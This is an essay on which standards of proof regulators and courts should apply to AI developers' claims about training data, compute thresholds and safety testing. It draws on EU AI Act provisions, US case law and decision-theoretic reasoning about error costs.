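# What standard of proof should apply to claims about how an AI model was trained

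## What developers claim, and what has to be decided about it

Companies and research institutes that build AI models make factual statements about what data and how much computing they used, where the machines were, and which safety tests they ran before release. Such a statement is a *training claim*. Regulators, courts and auditors have to decide whether to act on these claims, and the *standard of proof* is how sure they must be before they treat a disputed fact as established. Legal systems developed their standards for contracts, accidents and crimes, where both sides often hold some of the evidence, but nearly all the evidence for a training claim is on the developer's own computers.

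The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Officials in Brussels now have to decide how far to believe the answers.

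### How training works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, and a *training run* is the process that sets them. Software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of each next word-fragment, or *token*, with the one that follows in the text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across all the *training data*. Engineers can also turn images and sound into tokens.

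Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is an example of the scale of training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the larger of their first two models, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 graphics processors.

Developers and lawmakers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the larger Apertus model, that comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Its successor, Apertus 1.5, started from the finished weights and trained on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, which adds about 0.8 × 10^24 operations.

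European law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission says that makers of models above this threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It is now reviewing the threshold. Both generations of Apertus stay below the threshold, but a model of the same size would cross it at about 24 trillion tokens. A developer that trained such a model on 25 trillion tokens and reported 20 trillion would therefore appear exempt from the extra duties.

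After *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, developers train the model on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length. These examples are also training data, so a claim about "the training data" that covers only pretraining is incomplete.

Training a large model takes a long time. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the first Apertus campaign, which ran for several months on the Alps supercomputer with a workload that does not tolerate hardware faults. Engineers therefore save the model's weights at intervals so that they can resume from the last copy after a crash. Each copy is a *saved model state*, or checkpoint, and a series of them records how the model developed.

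Together with logs, data lists and settings, these copies make up the *training record*. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a good record could hold: the identity and version of each dataset and the policy for sampling from it, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate and random seeds, the type of processor, and the start and end times of the run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law already requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes details of the development process, and to give it to the AI Office on request. But Tan and colleagues observe that developers rarely tie their claims to a cryptographic fingerprint computed from the exact model files. Without such a tie, a developer could hand over a complete and genuine record of some other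 run.

The last step before release is safety testing. Testers give the trained model questions or tasks, such as a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and grade its responses. Some tests are fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring, while in others specialists probe the model by hand. Tan and colleagues classify test summaries separately, as "release claims". For a regulator, these summaries belong with the other claims because they also describe events in a model's past, witnessed mostly by the developer's own staff.

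### Three kinds of claim

A hypothetical developer, Moyle, releases a model and says that it used only licensed data, trained the model in Ireland with fewer than 10^25 operations, and tested before release whether the model would help with biological weapons. The first claim is about data, the second about the amount and location of computing, and the third about safety testing.

Real developers make all of these claims. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) state that they trained only on openly available data and used no paywalled sources. They report that the first generation was trained on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss national computing centre. They also give token counts for every stage of the second generation's training, from which anyone can estimate the number of computing operations used. An appendix covers manual evaluations before release, with a heading for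 chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Apertus is unusual because its makers also published the data lists, the code and the intermediate saved states. The most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, as Xu and colleagues point out, and even the strongest openly released ones typically come without their data or code. Moyle is a more typical developer, so outsiders have only its model and its claims about how the model was trained.

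Before anyone can prove or disprove a claim, it needs a definite meaning, and here even careful developers leave room. Xu and colleagues write in their summary that they respect the wishes of website owners who have opted out of crawling. How much that amounts to depends on the reading, as their figures for MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, make plain. Removing the sites on their exclusion list cost them roughly 2 per cent of it. Keeping only sites that appear in their database of opt-out files would have cost roughly 96 per cent. They took the milder rule, so most of what they kept came from sites on which the database had no entry. "We excluded every site we knew to have opted out" would then be a fair description, and "we used only sites we knew to have no objection" would not. (They disclose all this, and record the datasets for which filtering by site was technically impossible.)

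Moyle's statements are loose in the same way. "Licensed" might mean a contract with each rights-holder, or an open licence that a third party attached to a dataset it had no right to license. "Fewer than 10^25 operations" might or might not include a run that Moyle abandoned halfway. "Tested" could mean anything from an afternoon of chatting with the model to months of work by virologists, and the version tested may have been earlier than the one Moyle released.

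A developer can also make a false training claim without lying. Xu and colleagues discarded their first attempt at the opening training stage of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, partly because the text data had lost its high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code without any alert. The files were scattered across personal working directories with no single list, and the launch scripts picked up only some of them. If anyone had asked during that run what the model was training on, the team would presumably have described the mixture it intended. The team had a warning because the model's scores on text tests fell and did not recover. A few thousand unlicensed books among trillions of tokens would probably not affect the scores this way, and a developer with scattered files could deny in good faith having trained on them.

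### Positive and negative claims

Most claims about how a model was trained combine *positive claims*, that something happened, with *negative claims*, that something did not. The difference affects what evidence can establish.

Moyle's statement about biological-weapons tests is positive, so Moyle can support it by producing the questions, the model's answers and the people who graded them. It is also a modest statement, since it would be true of a model that failed every test. "Only licensed data" is harder to prove because it combines a positive claim, that Moyle used certain datasets under certain licences, with a negative one, that it used nothing else. A complete file of contracts is strong evidence for the positive claim but very little evidence for the negative one. The computing claim also has a positive and a negative part. Electricity bills and processor logs from an Irish data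 centre may show that a large run took place there, but not that Moyle did no part of the training in another country, or that the training used fewer than 10^25 operations in total.

The difficulty is reversed for an opponent. A single unlicensed book in the data refutes "only licensed data", if the opponent can find it. An opponent who doubts that the tests took place has to prove that they didn't, and will mostly have to rely on Moyle being unable to produce a record it should have.

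### Who decides, and what follows

Moyle's statements may come before several deciders, who have different powers and different things to lose.

A regulator may have to decide whether to permit the model's release, or whether to punish Moyle afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a company intentionally or negligently gives incorrect or misleading answers or breaches the underlying duties. A muddle over scattered files would therefore leave it in dispute whether Moyle's statement was false and whether Moyle ought to have known.

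A court may have to assess the same statement in a lawsuit. A publisher that believes Moyle copied its books can sue for damages, and the judge or jury must then decide a question of fact about the training data, possibly one that no regulator has investigated. Courts also review what regulators do.

An auditor cannot punish anyone. It examines the evidence and states an opinion, which customers, insurers or investors rely on when they sign a contract or set a price. A foreign government may likewise only have to decide whether to rely on the claim. If it had agreed to hold its own developers below some limit on computing so long as others did the same, it would need to know whether Moyle's figure was true, and it might have no legal way to make Moyle answer. Nobody is fined when a government relies on a statement, but if the statement is false, the harm could be larger than any fine.

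### Who must prove, how sure, and by what evidence

A demand that developers "prove" their claims may be about who has to provide the proof, how sure the decider must be, or what kind of evidence counts. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications and information policy, begins with the position that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. That position assigns the burden of proof but leaves open whether a claim must be more likely than not or almost beyond doubt. The agency then discusses certification by an independent body, which bears on what kind of evidence counts.

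The three questions become distinct once Moyle is in court. Suppose the publisher sues over its books and the evidence is evenly balanced at the close of the case. Moyle wins if the publisher had to prove that Moyle used the books, but the publisher wins if Moyle had to prove that it did not. The party that had to prove its case, and therefore loses a tie, carries the *burden of persuasion*.

If the publisher bears that burden, and stronger evidence leads the court to think it 70 per cent likely that Moyle used the books, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. The publisher wins under the ordinary American civil standard, *preponderance of the evidence* (more likely true than not), but probably loses under the stricter standard of *clear and convincing evidence* (highly probable).

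*Verification* concerns the kind of evidence required. It is a check that does not depend on the developer's word and would probably fail if the claim were false. It is separate from the two legal standards, though people sometimes treat it as a stricter standard above them. Suppose the head of Moyle's data team testifies under oath and hostile questioning, and convinces the judge that the company used only licensed data. The testimony may satisfy either legal standard, but it would fail a rule that required verification, however honest the witness seemed, because it is still Moyle's word.

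A claim can pass a verification check and still be doubtful. Suppose an inspector's method catches four out of five false claims and never rejects a true one. If the inspector checks 100 claims and 70 are false, all 30 true claims will pass, along with 14 false ones. A claim that passes therefore has about a 68 per cent chance of being true (30 out of 44), which makes it more likely true than not, but not highly probable. A legislature that writes "developers must verify their training data" has chosen a kind of evidence, but it must still decide how sure the regulator has to be and who loses if the check is inconclusive.

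## Preponderance, and clear and convincing evidence

American courts use three main standards of proof. Preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not) is enough in ordinary civil cases, such as the publisher's suit against Moyle. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, defines it as evidence that leaves jurors with "a firm belief or conviction that it is highly probable" that a party's factual claims are true.

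None of the three standards has an official number. Scholars who use numbers put preponderance at anything above 0.5, clear and convincing evidence at perhaps 0.75 to 0.8, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at around 0.95, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Judges are warier of using numbers. When Judge Jack Weinstein informally surveyed federal judges in New York in the 1970s, they did not agree on what probability proof beyond a reasonable doubt required, according to *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law.

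### The default and its exceptions

If a civil statute sets no standard of proof, American courts nearly always apply preponderance. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). Several sales representatives sued EMD Sales, a food distributor, for overtime pay, and the company argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom federal law exempts. The employer has the burden of proving an exemption, and the trial judge required clear and convincing evidence of it. EMD lost at trial and on appeal. Every other federal appeals court that had ruled on the question applied preponderance, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with them. The justices found that preponderance was already the default when Congress passed the overtime law in 1938, and that it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion".

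They listed three main circumstances in which courts depart from the preponderance standard. Congress may write a higher standard into a statute, as it has for some whistleblower claims. The Constitution may require one, as it does in certain free-speech cases and before a state ends a parent's rights. And in rare cases a court may require one because the government wants to take "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as taking away a person's citizenship, that is "more dramatic than entering an award of money damages or other conventional relief".

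The employees gave policy reasons for adding overtime cases to this list. They argued that fair wages serve the public as well as the worker, and that workers cannot waive their right to them. The Court answered that laws against job discrimination also serve the public, yet courts apply the preponderance standard to them, and that whether someone can waive a right does not determine the standard of proof. The employees also pointed out that employers control much of the evidence. The Court rejected this argument too, because employers hold "most of the cards" in discrimination cases as well.

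After *E.M.D. Sales*, a federal court is unlikely to accept the argument that developers should have to prove training claims by clear and convincing evidence because they control even more of the evidence than employers do. But the justices were deciding what courts should do when Congress has set no standard, and they declined to "choose sides in a policy debate", so Congress can still choose a higher one. Control of the evidence is a better reason for making a developer produce its records, or for moving the burden of persuasion onto it, than for demanding more certainty. A higher standard would still apply after Moyle had handed over complete logs and largely removed the imbalance.

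### Why there is a middle standard

The fullest explanation of the middle standard comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. A jury decided against him on "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. He argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions.

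It explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties. Society has little concern with who wins a private dispute over money, so the parties share that risk about equally. Someone who faces indefinite confinement should not share it equally, because a mistaken commitment could injure him far more than a mistaken release could harm the state. Texas also had no interest in confining people who were neither ill nor dangerous, so it was unclear what the state would gain from a standard that made such mistakes more likely.

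The Court stopped short of the criminal standard partly because doctors and relatives keep observing a patient and can correct a mistaken commitment. It also worried that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for a state ever to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, so seriously ill people would go without treatment. The same worry applies to training claims. If nobody can firmly prove a negative claim such as "we used no unlicensed books", a very high standard would lead to rejecting the claims of honest developers as well as dishonest ones.

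The justices acknowledged that no one knew much about the practical effect of distinguishing between the standards. They had found no study of how juries apply all three, and they assumed that people understand the middle one least. They defended the distinction partly for its symbolic value.

Courts have also used the middle standard where nobody's liberty was at stake. In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), Colorado wanted to divert part of a river that only farms and industry in New Mexico had used. The U.S. Supreme Court required Colorado to show that its factual claims were "highly probable", since disrupting established uses typically does certain and immediate harm, while the benefits of a diversion may be speculative. Colorado lost. It had argued that New Mexico could save water but identified no specific measures for doing so, and it had no definite plan for using the water itself.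 A developer asking permission to release a model is in a similar position, because it wants to make a change that may harm others. The precedent is narrow, though. It concerned a dispute between two states that the Supreme Court heard directly, and *E.M.D. Sales* does not mention it.

### Hearings before an agency

A dispute over a training claim may well begin with a regulator, and the main American case on hearings inside federal agencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had found by a preponderance of the evidence that Steadman, who managed several mutual funds, had broken antifraud and other rules. It permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or registered investment companies. Steadman argued that such severe penalties, when based on circumstantial evidence of intent, required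 clear and convincing proof.

Seven justices disagreed. The Administrative Procedure Act, which generally governs how federal agencies work, allows a sanction only in accordance with "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". The majority read "substantial" as requiring a certain quantity of evidence, and concluded from a House report on the bill that Congress had meant a preponderance. Justice Powell, dissenting with Justice Stewart, objected that the common law had required clear and convincing proof of fraud. He added that a lifetime ban from one's profession is far harsher than many criminal penalties, which require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

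Steadman made no constitutional claim, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the Constitution would ever require a higher standard. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Court also applied preponderance to private suits for securities fraud, despite the common-law tradition that Powell had relied on.

A developer that lost before an agency could appeal, but the reviewing court would check only that the record contains evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, as the majority in *Steadman* explained. The court would not reweigh the evidence, so it could uphold a finding that it would not have made itself.

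### Fines, release bans and recalls

If Congress prohibited false statements to a regulator about how a model was trained but set no standard of proof, the standard for a fine would almost certainly be preponderance. *E.M.D. Sales* lists a 1914 civil-penalty suit among the cases where preponderance was enough. It also lists triple damages for patent infringement, so a large sum does not by itself raise the standard.

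The exception requires unusual action against an individual. A ban on releasing a model is coercive in the everyday sense and could cost the developer more than any fine, but governments routinely order companies to stop selling things. Moyle is also a company and would lose a product, whereas the people in the Court's examples stood to lose their liberty, their children or their citizenship. Even Steadman, an individual who lost his profession, did not get the higher standard. An order to recall a model that customers already use would disrupt more people, but product recalls are also ordinary regulation.

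Moyle's lawyers might have a stronger argument under the Constitution. If a court treated publishing a model's weights as speech, a ban could raise a First Amendment claim, and the Supreme Court has required clear and convincing evidence in some First Amendment cases. However, the cases the Court cites are about libel, so applying them to model weights would be new. Preponderance is the likely standard for all three sanctions unless a legislature sets a different one.

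### The case for a higher standard

The best case for a standard higher than preponderance concerns a developer that relies on its own training claims to get permission to release a model. The argument has four premises: sharing the risk of error equally makes sense only if accepting a false claim is about as bad as rejecting a true one; for some training claims, the two mistakes are not equally bad; the developer can provide strong proof; and officials can tell strong proof from adequate proof. If all four hold, the law should require clear and convincing evidence for those claims.

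The Supreme Court reasoned in *Addington* that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties, and few people dispute this premise. Decision theorists have turned it into a formula that sets the threshold according to how harmful one kind of mistake is compared with the other.

Whether one mistake is worse than the other depends on the claim. Suppose Moyle says it tested its model for help with biological weapons and found none. If the regulator wrongly accepts this, people with no part in the dispute could be harmed, and Moyle cannot take back copies of the weights once it has published them. If the regulator wrongly rejects it, Moyle loses some months. The delay could also hurt others, such as patients if the model would have sped up drug research, but the possible harm from wrongly accepting the claim still looks much greater. A false claim about book licences, however,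 mostly costs publishers money, and preponderance is the usual standard for disputes over money.

The developer can plausibly provide strong proof of positive claims, such as Moyle's statement that it ran certain safety tests. Strong proof of negative claims may not exist, and if it doesn't, requiring clear and convincing evidence amounts to a ban on release.

The weakest premise is that officials can tell the standards apart. If judges cannot agree on what the criminal standard means, a statute requiring "clear and convincing" evidence may change the tone of decisions more than their outcome. Specialist regulators could distinguish the standards better than juries, particularly if the law listed the records they should expect to see, but that list would then probably matter more than the wording of the standard.

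Requiring clear and convincing evidence has the opposite effect when the regulator has the burden of proof. An accusation that Moyle lied about its data resembles an accusation of fraud, and *Addington* notes that some jurisdictions require more than a preponderance in fraud cases to protect the defendant's reputation. If a statute copied this rule, Moyle could make false claims about training with less risk, because most of the evidence against it is on its own computers. Anyone who calls for clear and convincing evidence in AI regulation should therefore specify who would have to provide it.

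### Is a standard of proof a probability?

Two puzzles that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977 suggest that the natural reading of preponderance, as a probability above one half, is too simple. Both puzzles can arise with training claims.

The *conjunction problem* concerns cases with several elements. Suppose a regulator can fine Moyle only if it proves that Moyle made a certain statement, that the statement was false, and that Moyle was careless in making it. The regulator proves each element to a probability of 0.8. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which only just passes. Now add a fourth element, also at 0.8: that the model was powerful enough for the law to apply. The chance that all four are true is 0.41. Every element has passed the test, yet Moyle probably does not deserve the fine. (Real elements often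 go together, since a careless company is more likely to make false statements. This makes the problem smaller but does not remove it.)

The same arithmetic applies to developers who have to prove their own claims. "We used only licensed data" is a claim about every dataset. If Moyle used twenty datasets, and each is independently 95 per cent likely to have a valid licence, the claim is only 36 per cent likely to be true.

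Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, denies that there is a paradox. Lazic argues that the law requires each element to meet the standard, so nobody needs the joint probability, and that anyone who wants to combine the elements should use odds. In Lazic's example, two elements have a probability of 0.7 each, which gives a joint probability of 0.49. Multiplying the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 on each element gives about 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. But this compares the chance that both elements are true (0.49) only with the chance that both are false (0.09). It leaves out the 0.42 chance that just one is true, in which case the defendant should also win. For Moyle, the same method gives 64 to 1 with three elements and 256 to 1 with four, so adding an element makes the case for the fine look stronger even though it makes it less likely that Moyle deserves the fine.

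The American evidence scholars Pardo and Allen avoid the multiplication. In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2007), they argue that explanation accounts for legal proof better than probability does. On their theory, *relative plausibility*, a civil court compares the two sides' accounts as wholes and prefers the one that better explains the evidence. The regulator might argue that Moyle's staff copied a pirate library and never checked the company's statement, and Moyle might argue that a supplier had mislabelled the files. This is probably close to how judges and jurors think, but the better of two accounts can still be improbable. If the regulator's account has a probability of 0.41 and Moyle's has 0.2, the regulator wins even though its account is probably false.

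A comparison also needs two accounts, and a defendant does not have to offer one. Schachtman Law raises this objection to law professor Edward Cheng's related proposal to compare the probabilities of the two sides' stories. A defendant who presents no evidence may still rightly win by discrediting the plaintiff's expert in cross-examination.

Cohen's other puzzle, the *gatecrasher case*, has only one disputed fact. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can tell who paid. They sue one spectator, picked at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, so on the simple reading the organisers should win. They could then sue the other 999 and win every time, including against the people who had paid. Most people find this unacceptable. A publisher would be making a similar argument if it showed that 60 per cent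 of large developers had trained on a certain pirated library, and sued Moyle on that figure alone. (A statistical test of Moyle's own model would be another matter, since its result could depend on what Moyle did.)

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a bus accident to explain such cases. Courts will accept an eyewitness who says the bus was the Blue Bus Company's, even if she is right only about 70 per cent of the time, but they are reluctant to rely on the fact that the company runs most of the buses in town. The paper attributes this difference to *sensitivity*. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have given a different answer, but the company's market share would have been the same. Likewise, the industry figure of 60 per cent would hardly change if Moyle had licensed every book.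 *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (Enoch and Fisher) describes statistical evidence as inferior for this reason. Verification also requires sensitive evidence, because a false claim would probably fail it.

It is less clear why a court should care about sensitivity if a statistic is just as likely to lead to the right answer. The three philosophers later wrote in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that they had never thought their explanation could justify the law's practice by itself. Incentives give courts a better reason to care. If courts held developers liable on the basis of industry-wide figures, Moyle would face the same liability whether it licensed its books or copied them illegally, so it would have less reason to pay for licences.

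Some writers reject the intuition. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can suffice for a civil judgment or even a conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some American appeals courts have accepted an uncorroborated DNA match from a database search as enough for a guilty verdict. Such a case rests largely on a statistic about how rare the profile is. DNA is an imperfect precedent for the rodeo case, however, because a match is sensitive, meaning that there would probably have been no match if the suspect had not left the traces.

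For training claims, the most useful reply concerns the *weight of evidence*, meaning how complete the evidence is, whichever side it favours. A probability of 0.6 is a poorer basis for a verdict when it comes from an industry figure than when both sides have examined Moyle's logs. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should not find a defendant liable if evidence one would reasonably expect is missing. This does not solve the rodeo case, where no further evidence exists, but a developer usually has a training record or ought to have one.

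Lazic suggests accounting for the completeness of evidence by adjusting the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The decider raises this ratio to a power between 0 and 1, using lower powers for less complete evidence. Suppose the publisher's evidence is nine times more probable if Moyle copied its books than if it did not, and the odds were even beforehand. Without this adjustment, the probability of copying is 0.9. With a power of one half, the ratio falls from 9 to 3 and the probability to 0.75.

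Lazic concedes that choosing the power may be difficult. The formula also weakens the publisher's case whoever caused the gap in the evidence, so Moyle would benefit from having deleted its logs. A court therefore also has to ask who could have supplied the missing evidence. A legislature could prevent many of these problems by stating whether the standard applies to each element or to the whole claim, and by listing the records whose absence counts against the party that should have kept them.

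### Fines in the European Union

When EU courts review a fine imposed by the European Commission, they weigh the evidence freely rather than applying named standards like the American ones. Most of their rulings on such fines come from competition law, where the Commission has the burden of proof. In *JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004), a case about a cartel of steel-tube makers, the EU's lower court applied a stricter standard than preponderance. It required evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place, and it gave the companies the benefit of any remaining doubt because they are presumed innocent.

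But individual pieces of evidence need not be that strong, because the judges assess them together. Cartels meet in secret and keep few papers, so in *Aalborg Portland v Commission* (2004) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that the Commission will often have to infer an infringement from coincidences and fragments of evidence that have no other plausible explanation.

The Court of Justice applies a lower standard of proof to predictions. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), a case about a merger of mobile phone companies, it held that the Commission need only show that the merger was more likely than not to harm competition significantly. An order restricting a model because of what it might do depends on a prediction, as a merger decision does, while a fine for a false answer concerns something that has already happened.

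The AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines on makers of general-purpose models, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the judges follow the competition cases, the Commission will have to firmly convince them that Moyle's answer was false, but it could do so with many small pieces of evidence.

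## How the cost of mistakes sets the threshold

A regulator deciding whether to accept a training claim can make two mistakes. *False acceptance* is treating a false claim as true, and *false rejection* is treating a true claim as false or unproved. A stricter standard of proof leads to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. If the regulator can say how much worse one mistake would be than the other, it can calculate how sure it should be before accepting a claim.

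### Deriving the threshold

Take Moyle's claim that it tested its model for help with biological weapons and found none. Let p be the probability that this is true, A the cost of false acceptance and R the cost of false rejection. Accepting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × A. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × R. Accepting is the better choice when

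(1 − p) × A < p × R

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + R), so the regulator should accept the claim when

p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, as under the preponderance standard. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so costs of €9 billion and €1 billion give the same threshold as costs of €9 and €1.

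The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same rule to criminal trials and notes that this simple version leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. We can include them by defining A as how much worse the outcome is if the regulator accepts a false claim than if it rejects it, and R as how much worse the outcome is if it rejects a true claim than if it accepts it. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives a formula of this form from the values of all four possible outcomes of a trial.

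*On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation* (Page, 1983) uses an invented lawsuit to show how the losses from each kind of mistake set the threshold. An anti-nausea drug gives women relief worth $300 million, but if it causes birth defects, as the plaintiff alleges, it does $1 billion of damage. If the court wrongly treats the drug as safe, society suffers the damage but still gets the relief, so the mistake costs $700 million. If the court wrongly treats it as dangerous, society loses the $300 million. The court should therefore treat the drug as safe only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 700 / (700 + 300), or 0.7, so a probability of harm above 0.3 is enough to hold the manufacturer liable. The net harm from wrongly releasing an AI model is likewise the harm it does minus the good it does.

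Page also suggests why lawyers tend to assume that the two mistakes are equally bad in civil cases. If someone sues for $1 million, a wrong verdict costs the losing side $1 million. But that money only moves between the parties. The harm to society depends on how the verdict affects what other manufacturers decide to sell, and it is rarely the same for both mistakes. A publisher's suit against Moyle could have similar wider effects, because other developers might consider the result when deciding whether to pay for licences.

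### One claim, two decisions

Suppose the regulator examines Moyle's test logs and concludes that the claim about biological weapons is true with probability 0.7. Moyle wants permission to publish the model's weights, which it could never take back. The regulator thinks that wrongly relying on the claim would be nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to. If a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from permitting release and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from refusing. The regulator should refuse, because the claim's probability of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.9.

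The regulator could also fine Moyle for making a false statement. The possible mistakes are now fining a company that told the truth and letting off one that did not. If these are equally bad, the regulator should fine Moyle only if the probability that the claim is false exceeds 0.5. That probability is only 0.3, so the regulator should not fine Moyle, even though the claim is too weak to rely on.

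The regulator gives the claim the same probability both times, and only the consequences of being wrong differ. That is why it can act differently in the two cases, though Moyle might complain that it must either believe the claim or not. Given these consequences, it would permit release if the probability that the claim is true were above 0.9, impose a fine if it were below 0.5, and do neither in between. Similarly, a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the case to illustrate how a weaker standard can change the outcome, although the two juries did not hear identical evidence.

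When a claim falls between the two thresholds, another check may be worthwhile. Suppose the regulator sends the inspector from the earlier example, whose method misses one false claim in five and never rejects a true one. If Moyle's claim passes, its probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.92, which is enough for release. If it fails, the claim is false and the regulator can consider a fine. A false claim could still pass, which has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.54. Refusing outright has an expected cost of 0.7, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.16 units, or 16 per cent of the cost of a wrongful refusal.

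Legal systems don't usually adjust their standards this finely. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court uses the same standard for war crimes as a local court does for petty theft. Günther would let the threshold vary with the punishment an innocent person might suffer. In one illustration, convicting an innocent person of murder is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A lighter sentence would give a lower threshold.

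### Deterrence and chilling

So far, we have assumed that the claim is already true or false when the regulator looks at it. But the standard of proof can also affect whether developers make false claims in the first place. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the best threshold for punishing past acts depends on how well it deters harmful acts without discouraging, or *chilling*, good ones, and only loosely on the probability that the person in court is guilty.

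In Kaplow's model, some people have opportunities to commit harmful acts, and others have opportunities to commit benign acts that look similar. For example, the harmful act might be copying books and claiming to have licensed them, and the benign act might be buying licences and saying so, but keeping untidy records. Each developer compares what it would gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of coming to the authorities' attention, times the chance that a tribunal then finds it liable, times the size of the penalty. If the tribunal accepts weaker evidence of wrongdoing, the expected penalty rises for both developers.

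In an example from Kaplow, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty for harmful acts from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. Deterring each act prevents a harm of 300 but forgoes a private gain of about 105, so the net benefit is about 195. The lower threshold also raises the expected penalty for benign acts from 10 to 12, which chills acts worth about 11 each. Deterring one harmful act therefore justifies chilling up to 17 benign ones. If the expected penalty for benign acts instead rose from 60 to 62, each chilled act would be worth about 61, and deterring one harmful act would justify chilling only three.

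The result also depends on how many developers are close to changing their minds about buying licences. If nearly all of them already buy licences, or if copying is so profitable that nearly all would risk the fine, a slightly lower threshold will deter few of them.

The best threshold can therefore be far above or far below preponderance. Kaplow would require very strong evidence if the harmful act does little damage and many good acts resemble it, but much weaker evidence if the act does extreme damage and few good acts resemble it. Higher stakes alone do not justify stronger proof, because if the harms, benefits and penalties all become ten times as large, both sides of the comparison grow equally and the threshold stays the same. If only the harm grows, the threshold for punishment should fall, although lawyers often say that graver accusations need better proof. On this reasoning, the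 more dangerous a false claim about biological weapons would be, the surer a regulator should be that the claim is true before permitting release, and the less evidence it should need that the claim is false before imposing a fine.

Kaplow also criticises the usual standards for relying on the probability of guilt, which depends partly on who else comes before the court. Suppose a pattern of missing logs appears in 10 per cent of cases where the developer lied and 5 per cent of cases where it told the truth. If a court sees 100 cases of each kind, the pattern appears in ten dishonest cases and five honest ones, so a developer with missing logs has probably lied. If deterrence then works and only 20 dishonest cases reach the court, the pattern appears in two dishonest cases and still in five honest ones. The evidence is as strong as before, but the developer now wins under the preponderance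 standard. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows how to write legal tests as a minimum likelihood ratio instead. The evidence here has a likelihood ratio of 2 in both situations.

A court's record of correct verdicts is also a poor measure of how well the law works. Kaplow imagines a town where police ticket parked cars at random and judges decide each case by flipping a coin. Paying the meter doesn't change a driver's risk of a fine, so the fines deter no one from parking without paying. Since nobody pays, the court never convicts an innocent driver.

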